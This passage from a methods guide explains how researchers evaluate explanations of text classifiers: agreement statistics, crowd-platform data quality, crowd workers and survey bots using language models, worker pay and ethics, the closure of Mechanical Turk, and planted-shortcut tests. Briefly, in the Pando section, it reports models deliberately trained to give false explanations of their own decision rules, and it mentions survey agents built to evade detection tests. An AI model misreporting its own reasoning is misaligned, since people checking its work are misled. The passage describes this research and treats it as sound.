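The three workers' answers for each list form three pairs, so each study has 15 pairs. In each study, four of these pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement is 4/15, or 0.267. Study A has nine positive and six negative answers. Pairing all 15 answers regardless of list gives 105 pairs, of which 9 × 6 = 54 disagree. The chance disagreement is therefore 54/105, or 0.514, and alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.514 = 0.48.

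Study B has thirteen positive answers and two negative ones, so 26 of the 105 pairs of answers differ. The chance disagreement falls to 0.248, and alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.248 = −0.08. Workers agreed in 73 per cent of pairs in both studies, but in study B they would have agreed about as often by chance. The same effect occurs in real data from a political science task with few positive cases, where Nakamura and colleagues agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time but alpha was only 0.37.

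Fleiss' kappa is similar, but it calculates chance agreement from the overall shares of the labels (0.6 and 0.4 in study A), which gives a kappa of 0.44 here. With more answers, the two measures are nearly equal. Alpha is more practical in that it allows texts to have different numbers of answers.

A low alpha can result from careless workers or from texts that are hard to judge. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had also divided the three researchers. Lists of random words would probably divide careful readers too, so the laboratory should calculate alpha separately for each explainer to check whether one explainer's lists are lowering the overall figure.

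### Why 750 answers are fewer than they seem

Each explainer in the example gets 750 answers, five for each of 150 reviews. If 80 per cent are right and all the answers are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. But some lists are easy and others hopeless, so one right answer about a list makes another more likely. A standard correction for this is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

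where N is the number of answers, m the number of answers per text and ρ the correlation between two answers about the same text. If ρ is 0.5, the 750 answers are worth 750 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 250, and the margin grows to 5.0 points. For the same money, 750 reviews with one answer each would give a more precise accuracy, but then the laboratory couldn't measure agreement.

Answers from the same worker are related too. Someone who chooses Positive whenever the words are unclear will make the same kind of mistake thirty times. A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of dependence together. For right and wrong answers, it has the form

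log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_e + u_w + v_t

where p is the probability that worker w gives the right answer about text t with explainer e. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ sets the level for random words, and β_e is the advantage of the explainer over random words. An advantage of 0.5 would raise an accuracy of 70 per cent to about 79. The terms u_w and v_t allow for a good or bad worker and an easy or difficult text. The model treats these as draws from two bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the curves are.

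If workers vary a great deal, the model treats some of the apparent differences between explainers as differences between the workers who happened to judge them, and the estimate of β_e becomes more uncertain. A fuller version of the model also lets the explainer's advantage differ from worker to worker and from text to text, which matters if LIME, for example, is excellent on a few reviews and useless on the rest.

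The HEDGE test used nine workers, which is too few to estimate how much workers vary, however many reviews they judge. A statistical model can't make up for having so few workers.

### Comparing the platforms

The quality of answers on MTurk was falling well before ChatGPT. In a 2020 study that Douglas and colleagues cite, Chmielewski and Kucker gave workers the same personality questionnaire over four years. Incoherent answers, contradictions and reports of impossible experiences became more common. In the same year, Kennedy and colleagues linked the problem to people who used rented servers to hide which country they were in.

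Many of the accounts that researchers took for bots probably belonged to people abroad who spoke little or no English and wanted the money. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman reached this conclusion in an investigation that found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale. Such workers are especially damaging to tests with word lists. One of AIM's lists for a negative review included "turkey", and only someone fluent in English would know that it can mean a flop.

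Douglas and colleagues ran the same survey on four commercial platforms and a student pool, with 2,729 participants in total. Participants on Prolific, a platform designed for research, and CloudResearch, which offers screened workers, were more likely than the MTurk, Qualtrics and student participants to pass attention checks, follow instructions, remember earlier information and work slowly enough to have read the questions. The total cost per participant who gave high-quality answers was $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 on Qualtrics.

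Each MTurk participant cost about $1.15 including Amazon's fee, so a cost of $4.36 per participant with high-quality answers implies that only about a quarter gave them, even though all had an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for Prolific.

Independent comparisons like this one are valuable because the platforms also publish their own. Researchers affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, reported that Prolific had the best data. The CloudResearch team replied that the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The Prolific team later added a second study with the filters on.

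### Workers who use language models

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of MTurk workers had used a language model for a writing task. The workers were asked to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, and because they already had summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to tell those summaries from ones they had generated with ChatGPT, and it classified about 99 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

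They then applied the classifier to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 of them (46 per cent) machine-written with a cut-off at a probability of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) with a cut-off at 98 per cent. The published range of 33 to 46 per cent comes from these two cut-offs. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few summaries. The 95 per cent intervals for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 per cent.

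The researchers recorded keystrokes to check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still get all five right about 24 per cent of the time. Workers had pasted 13 other summaries that shared little text with the original abstract. The classifier labelled ten of these machine-written, as one would expect if they came from ChatGPT.

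That July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment on Prolific, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They first estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model for the same kind of summary, then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Without any countermeasure, an estimated 27.6 per cent of workers used a language model. The estimate fell to 15.8 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use one and disabled copying and pasting. Asking only for a summary in the worker's own words made no clear difference.

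Workers who use a language model often don't admit it. The researchers identified 31 people who had almost certainly used one, because they had pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page or finished impossibly fast, and only 11 of them admitted it.

These percentages don't apply to most tests of explanations. Pasting ten words into ChatGPT takes longer than deciding that "awful, bad, boring" is negative, so a worker in 2023 had little reason to use it. Workers were more likely to use it for tasks that asked them to write reasons or edit reviews.

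### Programs that take the whole survey

By 2025, a program could fill in the whole questionnaire. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that gave coherent answers and passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks, as well as logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions designed to expose a machine when it answers too well. Attention checks are a poor defence because, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, researchers designed them to catch careless people, and language models follow complicated instructions reliably.

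Westwood's experiment shows what a program can do once someone gives it a survey, but it doesn't measure how many programs are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he doesn't distinguish between people who get help with some answers, programs that someone sends to a survey, and programs that maintain a platform account by themselves. Platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and look for odd patterns across many surveys, but Westwood's program didn't have to pass those checks. The reply's distinction is sound, although one of its authors works for Prolific, another used to advise the company, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

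The best estimate so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents (programs that can operate a web browser). Some tests caught almost no agents, and others failed too many real people. Five worked, but the standard attention check did not. The most effective test tracked typing and flagged an unusually fast or even rhythm, too few keystrokes or suspicious pasting. Two others hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. The remaining two were a multi-part reverse shibboleth and Google's reCAPTCHA. The table gives the share of participants who failed at least one of the five.

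| Source | Participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The 41 per cent may not all be programs. On MTurk, 37 per cent failed the typing test alone, which a person who pastes in answers can also fail. The tests may also miss people who get help from a language model but type the answer themselves. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, evaded every test it tried to. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

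A test of explanations often has only word lists and buttons, so there is no typing to measure. The laboratory in the example could ask workers to type a sentence about why they chose a label. Researchers used to ask for such reasons because bots couldn't write them, but *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* warns that language models now can. The sentence is still useful, mainly because the laboratory can measure how the worker typed it.

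### What happens to a test of human understanding

Suppose people can name the label from 90 per cent of one explainer's lists and 70 per cent of another's, while a language model gets 95 per cent right with both. If models give 40 per cent of the answers, the scores rise to 92 and 80 per cent, and the gap between the explainers shrinks from 20 points to 12. If workers clicking at random between two labels gave those answers instead, the gap would shrink by the same amount, but the scores would fall to 74 and 62 per cent, which might make the laboratory suspicious.

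When crowd workers consult a language model, the requester is unintentionally running a fidelity test with an unusually capable second model. Treviso and Martins kept their artificial layperson simple to avoid having such a capable second model.

Excluding participants who fail attention checks can increase the share of programs in the sample. Suppose 60 of 100 participants are people, of whom nine fail the check, and the other 40 are programs that all pass. Excluding the nine raises the programs' share from 40 to 44 per cent. Agreement between workers also becomes harder to interpret. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier labelled machine-written were much more alike than the others and kept more of the abstracts' important keywords. If the same is true of word lists, a high alpha could mean that the workers were careful or that they all asked the same chatbot.

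Replacing crowd workers with a language model may be sensible when the aim is to get correct labels. Nakamura and colleagues had three researchers and 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies using the same rules. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement with each other (alpha) was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an average agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did, even though the team had disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. Zhang, Mille and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated with expert judgements at 0.83, while those of three groups of crowd workers correlated at 0.10 or less, though the intervals were wide.

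A language model is still not a suitable participant in a test of human understanding. Such a test is meant to show when people fail to understand a list of words, and researchers will miss that failure if a worker has a model label the list correctly. Researchers who need to be sure that people are giving the answers can test them in person, as Hase and Bansal did. Those who stay online could give the same lists to several language models and compare the models' mistakes with the workers'. If the workers' mistakes fall on the same lists as a model's more often than the mistakes of people tested in person do, some workers have probably used a chatbot.

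### What papers leave out

Readers can judge these risks only if a paper describes its workers. Chen and colleagues report that nine MTurk workers judged phrases from 100 reviews in the HEDGE test. They don't report any entry conditions, attention checks, exclusions or measure of agreement, or how many workers judged each review. The score is the number of matching answers divided by the number of reviews, which suggests one answer per review. In that case, each worker would have judged about eleven reviews on average, and one careless worker could have moved a score by around eleven points, which is more than HEDGE's four-point lead over LIME.

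*Learning to Explain* doesn't make clear how neutral answers were counted. Bang and colleagues give the full breakdown, the number of workers per review, and the workers' qualification. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report how little their workers agreed about which model was better. Without that figure, a reader might have attributed the low scores on that task to the explainers alone.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues attached a Human Evaluation Datasheet, one of the standard forms for this information, which asks how a study recruited people and what it asked them to do. For explanation studies, such a form should include the number of different workers, the number of answers per text, and the exclusions and agreement for each explainer. It should also give the platform and the month of the experiment, because a worker on MTurk in 2018 couldn't have used ChatGPT to answer.

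## What crowd workers are paid and the end of Mechanical Turk

Requesters on Mechanical Turk set a price for each task (HIT), and workers received it if the requester approved their answer, however long the answer had taken. Suppose a laboratory pays 12 cents for naming the label from a list of ten words, and each list takes 40 seconds. A worker can do 90 lists an hour and earn $10.80. If the worker also spends 20 unpaid seconds per list searching for tasks, reading instructions and waiting for pages to load, that falls to 60 lists and $7.20 an hour. A paper that reports $10.80 counts only the time spent on the lists, so it overstates the worker's hourly wage.

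### Fees, bonuses and rejected work

The requester also paid Amazon a fee which, according to its *Pricing* page, was 20 per cent of rewards and bonuses, plus another 20 per cent of the reward if ten or more workers did the same HIT. The minimum fee was one cent per answer, so on a two-cent HIT it was half the worker's pay. Amazon charged 5 per cent more for workers with the Masters Qualification.

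Requesters could add bonuses, such as for correct answers. On Prolific, *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) paid £0.25 for each correct answer to questions that doubled as attention checks. A bonus like this suits simulation tests, where the model's output determines the right answer. Ratings have no right answer, and a bonus for agreeing with other raters would reward people for guessing the others' ratings.

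A requester could also reject an answer and pay nothing. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for this, but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. The agreement gave the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker had done it, with no stated exception for rejected work. Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rate. Someone with 990 approvals out of 1,000 could take HITs that required 99 per cent, but one more rejection would have shut them out. A laboratory that doubts an answer can leave it out of the analysis and still pay for it.

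### Where the two-dollar figure comes from

The best-known measurement of earnings on the platform is *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017). It used data from a browser plugin that showed workers the effective hourly pay of tasks (HITs) and recorded when they accepted, submitted or gave up each one. From September 2014 to January 2017, the plugin logged 3.8 million HITs by 2,676 workers, all of whom had chosen to install it.

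The simplest way to calculate a wage from these records is to divide a worker's total rewards by the total time between accepting and finishing each HIT. This counts some time twice, because workers often accept several HITs at once to reserve them. It also leaves out the time between HITs. Hara and colleagues therefore made two more estimates, one that merges overlapping HITs and one that also counts gaps of up to a minute as work. The table gives the hourly wage per worker.

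| Method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time from accepting to finishing each HIT | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Overlapping HITs merged | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Overlapping HITs merged, short gaps counted | $1.99 | $3.32 |

By the first method, only about 4 per cent of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Workers spent 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the data on HITs they accepted but didn't submit, which made up most of their unpaid time. The 45,778 hours is probably an overestimate. The median time on an abandoned HIT was 28 seconds and the mean was more than six minutes, so a few very long records make up most of the total, and some of those workers may have left the page open. Hara and colleagues removed extreme times for submitted HITs but apparently not for abandoned ones. However, their methods all ignore gaps of more than a minute, so they miss unpaid time such as a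 ten-minute search for work. Rejected HITs took up only 0.7 per cent of the time on HITs whose outcome was known, though workers may have abandoned some tasks to avoid a rejection.

The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for submitted work. Workers earned far less because a few low-paying requesters posted most of the HITs, including one who posted more than 400,000. Pay also varied by task. The median was $1.13 an hour for transcribing images, $4.88 for surveys and $8.94 for a category that included rating articles and sorting pictures. Tests of explanations are more like surveys or rating and sorting tasks than image transcription, so their workers may well have earned more than two dollars an hour.

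The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, still describes crowd workers as often earning less than $2 an hour. That was true of Mechanical Turk a decade ago, but it doesn't show what workers earn on other platforms today.

### Current rates

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. The minimum was £5 or $6.50 from 2014 until Prolific raised it. Researchers set a fixed reward for the whole session, and Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants take. Bonuses don't count towards the minimum. Participants screened out with Prolific's own tool receive at least £0.10 or $0.14. Those who give up or run out of time receive nothing unless the researcher chooses to pay them.

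Recent papers mostly report rates at or above the recommended level:

- *From SERPs to Sound* paid £9 an hour before bonuses.
- *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) advertised $1 for five minutes of transcription, which is $12 an hour.
- *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) paid about $12 an hour in one study and $20 in another.
- *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) paid $15 a session, or about $25 an hour, to people employed full time in particular occupations.

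Researchers paid these rates for time spent on their studies, not for time participants spent looking for studies. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) asked workers what hourly pay they would accept for studies with repeated sessions. The average was about $13 on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka, another crowd platform.

### Budgeting a test of three explainers

Suppose three explainers each produce a list of words for each of 500 reviews, and a laboratory wants five people to name the label from each list. That makes 500 × 3 × 5 = 7,500 judgements. At 40 seconds per judgement and $15 an hour, the work takes about 83 hours and costs $1,250. The laboratory could recruit 250 people to judge 30 lists each in 20-minute sessions.

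But each participant also has to read the instructions and do the training items. If that takes five minutes, the study needs about 104 hours of work instead of 83. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* gives a fee of 33.3 per cent of rewards for universities and non-profits and 42.857 per cent for companies, before any tax on the fee. These are the costs for a university:

| Hourly rate and time counted | Paid to participants | Total with Prolific's fee |
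|---|---|---|
| $8, lists only | $667 | $889 |
| $12, lists only | $1,000 | $1,333 |
| $15, lists only | $1,250 | $1,667 |
| $15, lists and instructions | $1,563 | $2,083 |

The estimate of 40 seconds should come from a pilot in which 20 or 30 people complete the whole session, including the instructions. Like the training items, the pilot should use reviews from outside the main study and include every explainer, because people may take longer over a list of random words than over "awful, bad, boring".

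If pay is based on the median completion time, about half of the participants earn less than the advertised hourly rate. If the median is 25 minutes and three-quarters of participants finish within 32, a laboratory that promises $15 an hour could pay $8.00 instead of $6.25, so that about three-quarters earn at least the promised rate. Prolific lets researchers raise the reward of a running study only if it falls below the minimum rate, so it is best to set the pay beforehand. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, guidance from an advocacy group run by Mechanical Turk workers, adds that stricter entry requirements should come with higher pay, so a laboratory that admits only workers who pass a difficult test should budget for more than the usual rate.

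### Whether higher pay improves the answers

Pay seems to have a clearer effect on who takes part and who finishes than on how well people answer. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a study with repeated sessions. Neither the initial pay nor later raises substantially affected performance, but pay did predict who dropped out and how fairly workers felt treated.

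A later experiment suggests that pay has a larger effect. In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) randomly assigned 225 participants to four groups to test higher pay and additional instructions. By Prolific's account, higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while the additional instructions made no measurable difference. But the groups were small, with about 56 people each, and Prolific earns more when researchers pay more, because its fee is a percentage of what participants receive.

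Low pay can also narrow the sample. Prolific cites *Unlocking Insights into Prolific*, an experiment by Aksoy and Nevo, as evidence that the lowest rate people will accept is related to their attention span and demographics. Based on the same research, Prolific puts the practical minimum at about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for 30-minute studies, well above the $8 an hour it allows.

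Drop-out can distort a comparison of explainers in the same way as excluding workers who fail attention checks, because workers shown the least informative lists may give up soonest. Better pay should reduce this problem, but it won't help workers recover the model's prediction from a list that contains too little information.

### Ethics review and consent

In the United States, most research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a university committee that checks the risks to participants. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) examined 6,776 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowd workers. Of these, 122 (17 per cent) mentioned payment and only 14 (2 per cent) mentioned ethics review. Other studies may have been reviewed without the paper mentioning it.

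Whether a study needs ethics review depends partly on whether it collects information about the workers themselves. The US regulation defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them. A simulation test measures what a person has understood, and a rating records their opinion, whereas marking the nouns in a sentence arguably reveals nothing about the worker. The case for treating a study as research on people is therefore stronger for most tests of explanations than for ordinary labelling.

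Many such tests are probably harmless enough for an exemption, but Shmueli and colleagues stress that only the board can grant one. New York University's board exempted the work in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), which collected language data and tested ways of collecting it. Paying the workers or leaving the results unpublished doesn't remove the need for review. Collecting only worker IDs doesn't remove it either, because Mechanical Turk's IDs were permanent and linked to the worker's Amazon account. Searching for an ID online could lead to the worker's product reviews and then to their name.

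Crowd work can harm workers even when it pays well. Shmueli and colleagues warn that offensive or violent texts can distress workers, which is a risk when they evaluate explanations of hate-speech classifiers. Workers' answers and response times can reveal their political views, mood or other sensitive information. Some workers may be in financial hardship and feel unable to refuse a task, and platform features such as daily earnings goals may encourage compulsive work.

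A laboratory testing explanations should therefore use the consent form to warn people about unpleasant texts and explain when they might not be paid. If it records typing to detect the use of language models, it should disclose that too. Random highlights are a useful control but don't explain any model, so the laboratory can state on the form that some highlights are random, without identifying them, and explain the rest afterwards.

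By late 2020, the NAACL conference was encouraging authors to add a section on ethical considerations. Association for Computational Linguistics conferences have since adopted a checklist on which authors state whether they report their instructions to participants, how they recruited and paid them, whether they obtained consent, and whether an ethics board approved or exempted the study. The checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but authors can still call a rate fair without saying how they measured working time.

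### How Mechanical Turk closed

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. Its notice said existing users would not be affected. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that the service would get no new features, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) predicted a complete shutdown. The platform closed permanently on 30 September, as a banner on the site had announced in late August.

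The banner gave no reason beyond "an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* quotes Krista Pawloski, a worker and Turkopticon organiser, saying the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors. Several news reports also cited Veselovsky and colleagues' estimate that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models, but there is no public evidence that the estimate influenced Amazon's decision.

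Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of users saw the banner and that most workers she encountered learned the news from each other. Amazon's email followed on 27 August. Kauffman started on the platform in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. Pawloski began in 2008 while on maternity leave and went full time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son.

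Some workers had lost access before the closure. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reported that Turkopticon had heard from about 30 people with locked accounts. Pawloski was one of them, and believed her account still held up to $200.

After the closure, requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work and pay bonuses. Amazon would automatically approve any work they hadn't reviewed by then, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Workers had until 30 November to confirm how they wanted to be paid, a deadline Amazon had extended by a month.

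### Repeating studies that used it

Amazon has named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). News reports suggest Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI for companies that need training data or expert judgements. The four recent papers with rates listed above all used Prolific, which suits academic experiments better than those services do. Four papers are too few to show how the whole field has moved, but the change could be large, since Shmueli and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk accounted for 80 per cent of the crowd tasks in their sample.

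Researchers can no longer repeat the L2X, VIBI or HEDGE experiments with workers from the original platform, or use it to contact earlier participants. The Masters Qualification that Bang and colleagues required has no exact equivalent elsewhere. Paying by the session also changes the task, because a Mechanical Turk worker could often do one HIT and leave, while a Prolific participant usually has to finish the whole session to be paid.

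Answers on Mechanical Turk had been getting worse for years before the closure, so a repeat in early 2026 would already not have reached the same kind of workers as in 2018. Now that the platform has closed, researchers can no longer give the same lists of words to workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific at the same time to measure how much the platform matters.

Human accuracy varied widely even between experiments on Mechanical Turk, so a new explainer's score on Prolific is not comparable with an old score from Mechanical Turk. Researchers need to test the new explainer, the old one and random words on the same reviews, with workers from the same pool. The budget above would cover these three conditions. The gap between the explainers may still change from one platform to another, but the comparison within the study is fair.

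Such a repeat is much easier if the original researchers have published the word lists, the instructions and each worker's answers, with the worker IDs replaced. Laboratories that used Mechanical Turk have until 28 January 2027 to view their transaction history and save Amazon's record of what they paid.

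## Checking the scores against known answers and against people

Even when researchers compare explainers fairly, on the same reviews and with workers from the same pool, they can check whether the right explanation scores higher only if they already know the model's reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues' ten-word classifiers met this condition, but they were far simpler than the networks people usually want explained. Later researchers have used ordinary networks and planted a rule in the training data.

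### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used single sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and relabelled the copies to follow a rule. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. There were three rules:

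- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also put lone tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a network couldn't predict it from one token alone.

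Bastings and colleagues then checked that the networks had learned the rules. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, at least 99.8 per cent. Networks trained only on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time on the same texts, so the texts contained no other clue to the label. A network could still have combined the planted tokens with a review's real sentiment, so they repeated the test on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

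An explainer passes if it ranks the planted tokens first. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that reached the top one or two places on IMDB reviews. A random ranking would score about 1 per cent or less.

| Explainer | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
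| Gradient, average | 41 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Gradient × input | 59 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99 | 62 | 61 | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| LIME | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, which the researcher turns into one score by either taking its length as a vector or averaging the numbers. With BERT, taking the length gives the best explainer in the table, while averaging gives one of the worst, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Some researchers had rejected the length because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counted for or against the label. This drawback doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find the shortcut.

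No explainer was best on both networks, and an explainer that worked for one token didn't always work for two. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every token in the single-token rule but only 35 per cent of the tokens in the context rule. These results come from one training run per network, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

### Models with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead trained networks on data with no rule to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT ten times on each of three such datasets, and the networks did no better than chance. An explainer still ranks some token first in each text, but over thousands of texts, each position should come first equally often unless the network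 or the explainer favours some positions.

Plain gradients favoured certain positions most. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, their distance from an even spread reached 0.66 with ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where they usually picked the start of the text. The distance for Integrated Gradients was 0.16.

It is hard to tell how much of this bias comes from the explainer. A network that has learned nothing useful may still react most strongly to its first token, and the gradient may correctly reflect this. Kamp and colleagues reply that explainers gave different results for the same network, so at least some of the bias must come from them. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the explainer that differed most from the others in the positions it chose was also furthest from an even spread. But if five explainers spread their choices fairly evenly and one doesn't, that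 one will almost inevitably be both the most different from the others and the furthest from an even spread.

They also calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness to check whether they could use these scores to identify the biased explainer. (The paper's prose swaps the two definitions, but its formulas are the usual ones.) For all six explainers, sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00 and comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01. The networks gave nearly the same output whatever the input, so the scores couldn't distinguish the explainers. Anyone reporting only sufficiency would have rated all six as excellent. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating two scores near zero as a warning that the model hasn't learned anything, which would also be useful for checking classifiers that fall back on a default answer.

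### Looking inside a model or asking it

An explainer can find planted words and still not help anyone predict the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own decision tree. Each input listed ten facts, such as colour and horsepower, and the tree used between one and four of them.

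They also varied what a model would say about itself. A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for an answer, a third learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest had no training in explanation. This matters because a tool for looking inside a model may appear useful when simply asking would have worked as well. Let D be some examples of the model's answers, V its own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Zhong and colleagues prove that

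gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about the answer to someone who already has the rest. If that is 0.02 (in natural units), even a perfect reader can gain at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation has already revealed the rule, there is nothing to gain.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that matched the model's answers, with margins of error of about two points.

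| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, also gradient-based | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but told to look for a tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

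When the model answered truthfully, asking it worked best. When it didn't, the two feature attributions helped by about three to five points, while three methods that examine the model's internal states or circuits gave no reliable benefit. The last row comes from an ordinary program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It did about as well as the gradient without access to the model's internals, so knowing what kind of rule to expect helped about as much as the attribution.

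Attributions helped much more with identifying which facts mattered. On models without explanation training, RelP raised an F1 score for the facts named in the guessed rule from 61.6 to 78.4. For the deepest trees, it raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8. A tree that uses four facts has 15 branching points, and a list of important facts doesn't show what happens at each point. Similarly, a heat map over a review can mark "not" and "bad" without showing how the classifier combines them.

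### Are planted rules like learned ones?

There is good evidence that networks learn shortcuts of this kind by themselves. Bastings and colleagues cite work on BERT classifiers that largely ignored the rest of an IMDB review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A rating resembles their multi-token rules, since "3" is much more informative in "3 out of 10" than alone. They also mention toxicity classifiers that react too strongly to words for social groups.

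A planted token determines the label every time and has no synonyms, whereas "superb" is a weaker clue that overlaps with "wonderful" and many other words. If a classifier adds up many such clues, no two words are the right answer. The facts in Pando come with labels, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that features in real models may be hidden or spread out. They argue that tools that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This seems mostly right, although a model may store a rule from a light round of extra training differently from something it learned over its whole original training, and a tool could be better at finding one than the other.

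I expect these tests to be better at ruling explainers out than at approving them. An explainer that misses a token that always determines the label deserves little trust with subtler clues. Finding such a token is easy, so an explainer that passes may still miss subtler ones.

### Comparing the scores with one another

The computed scores can contradict each other on real models without planted rules. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranks four explanations of a classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked worst by sufficiency but best by the share of words that had to be deleted, most important first, before the label changed. The explanation from a method that deletes one word at a time ranked best by sufficiency and worst by the other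 score.

To decide which score to trust, they measured how often each one prefers the better of two explanations, u and v:

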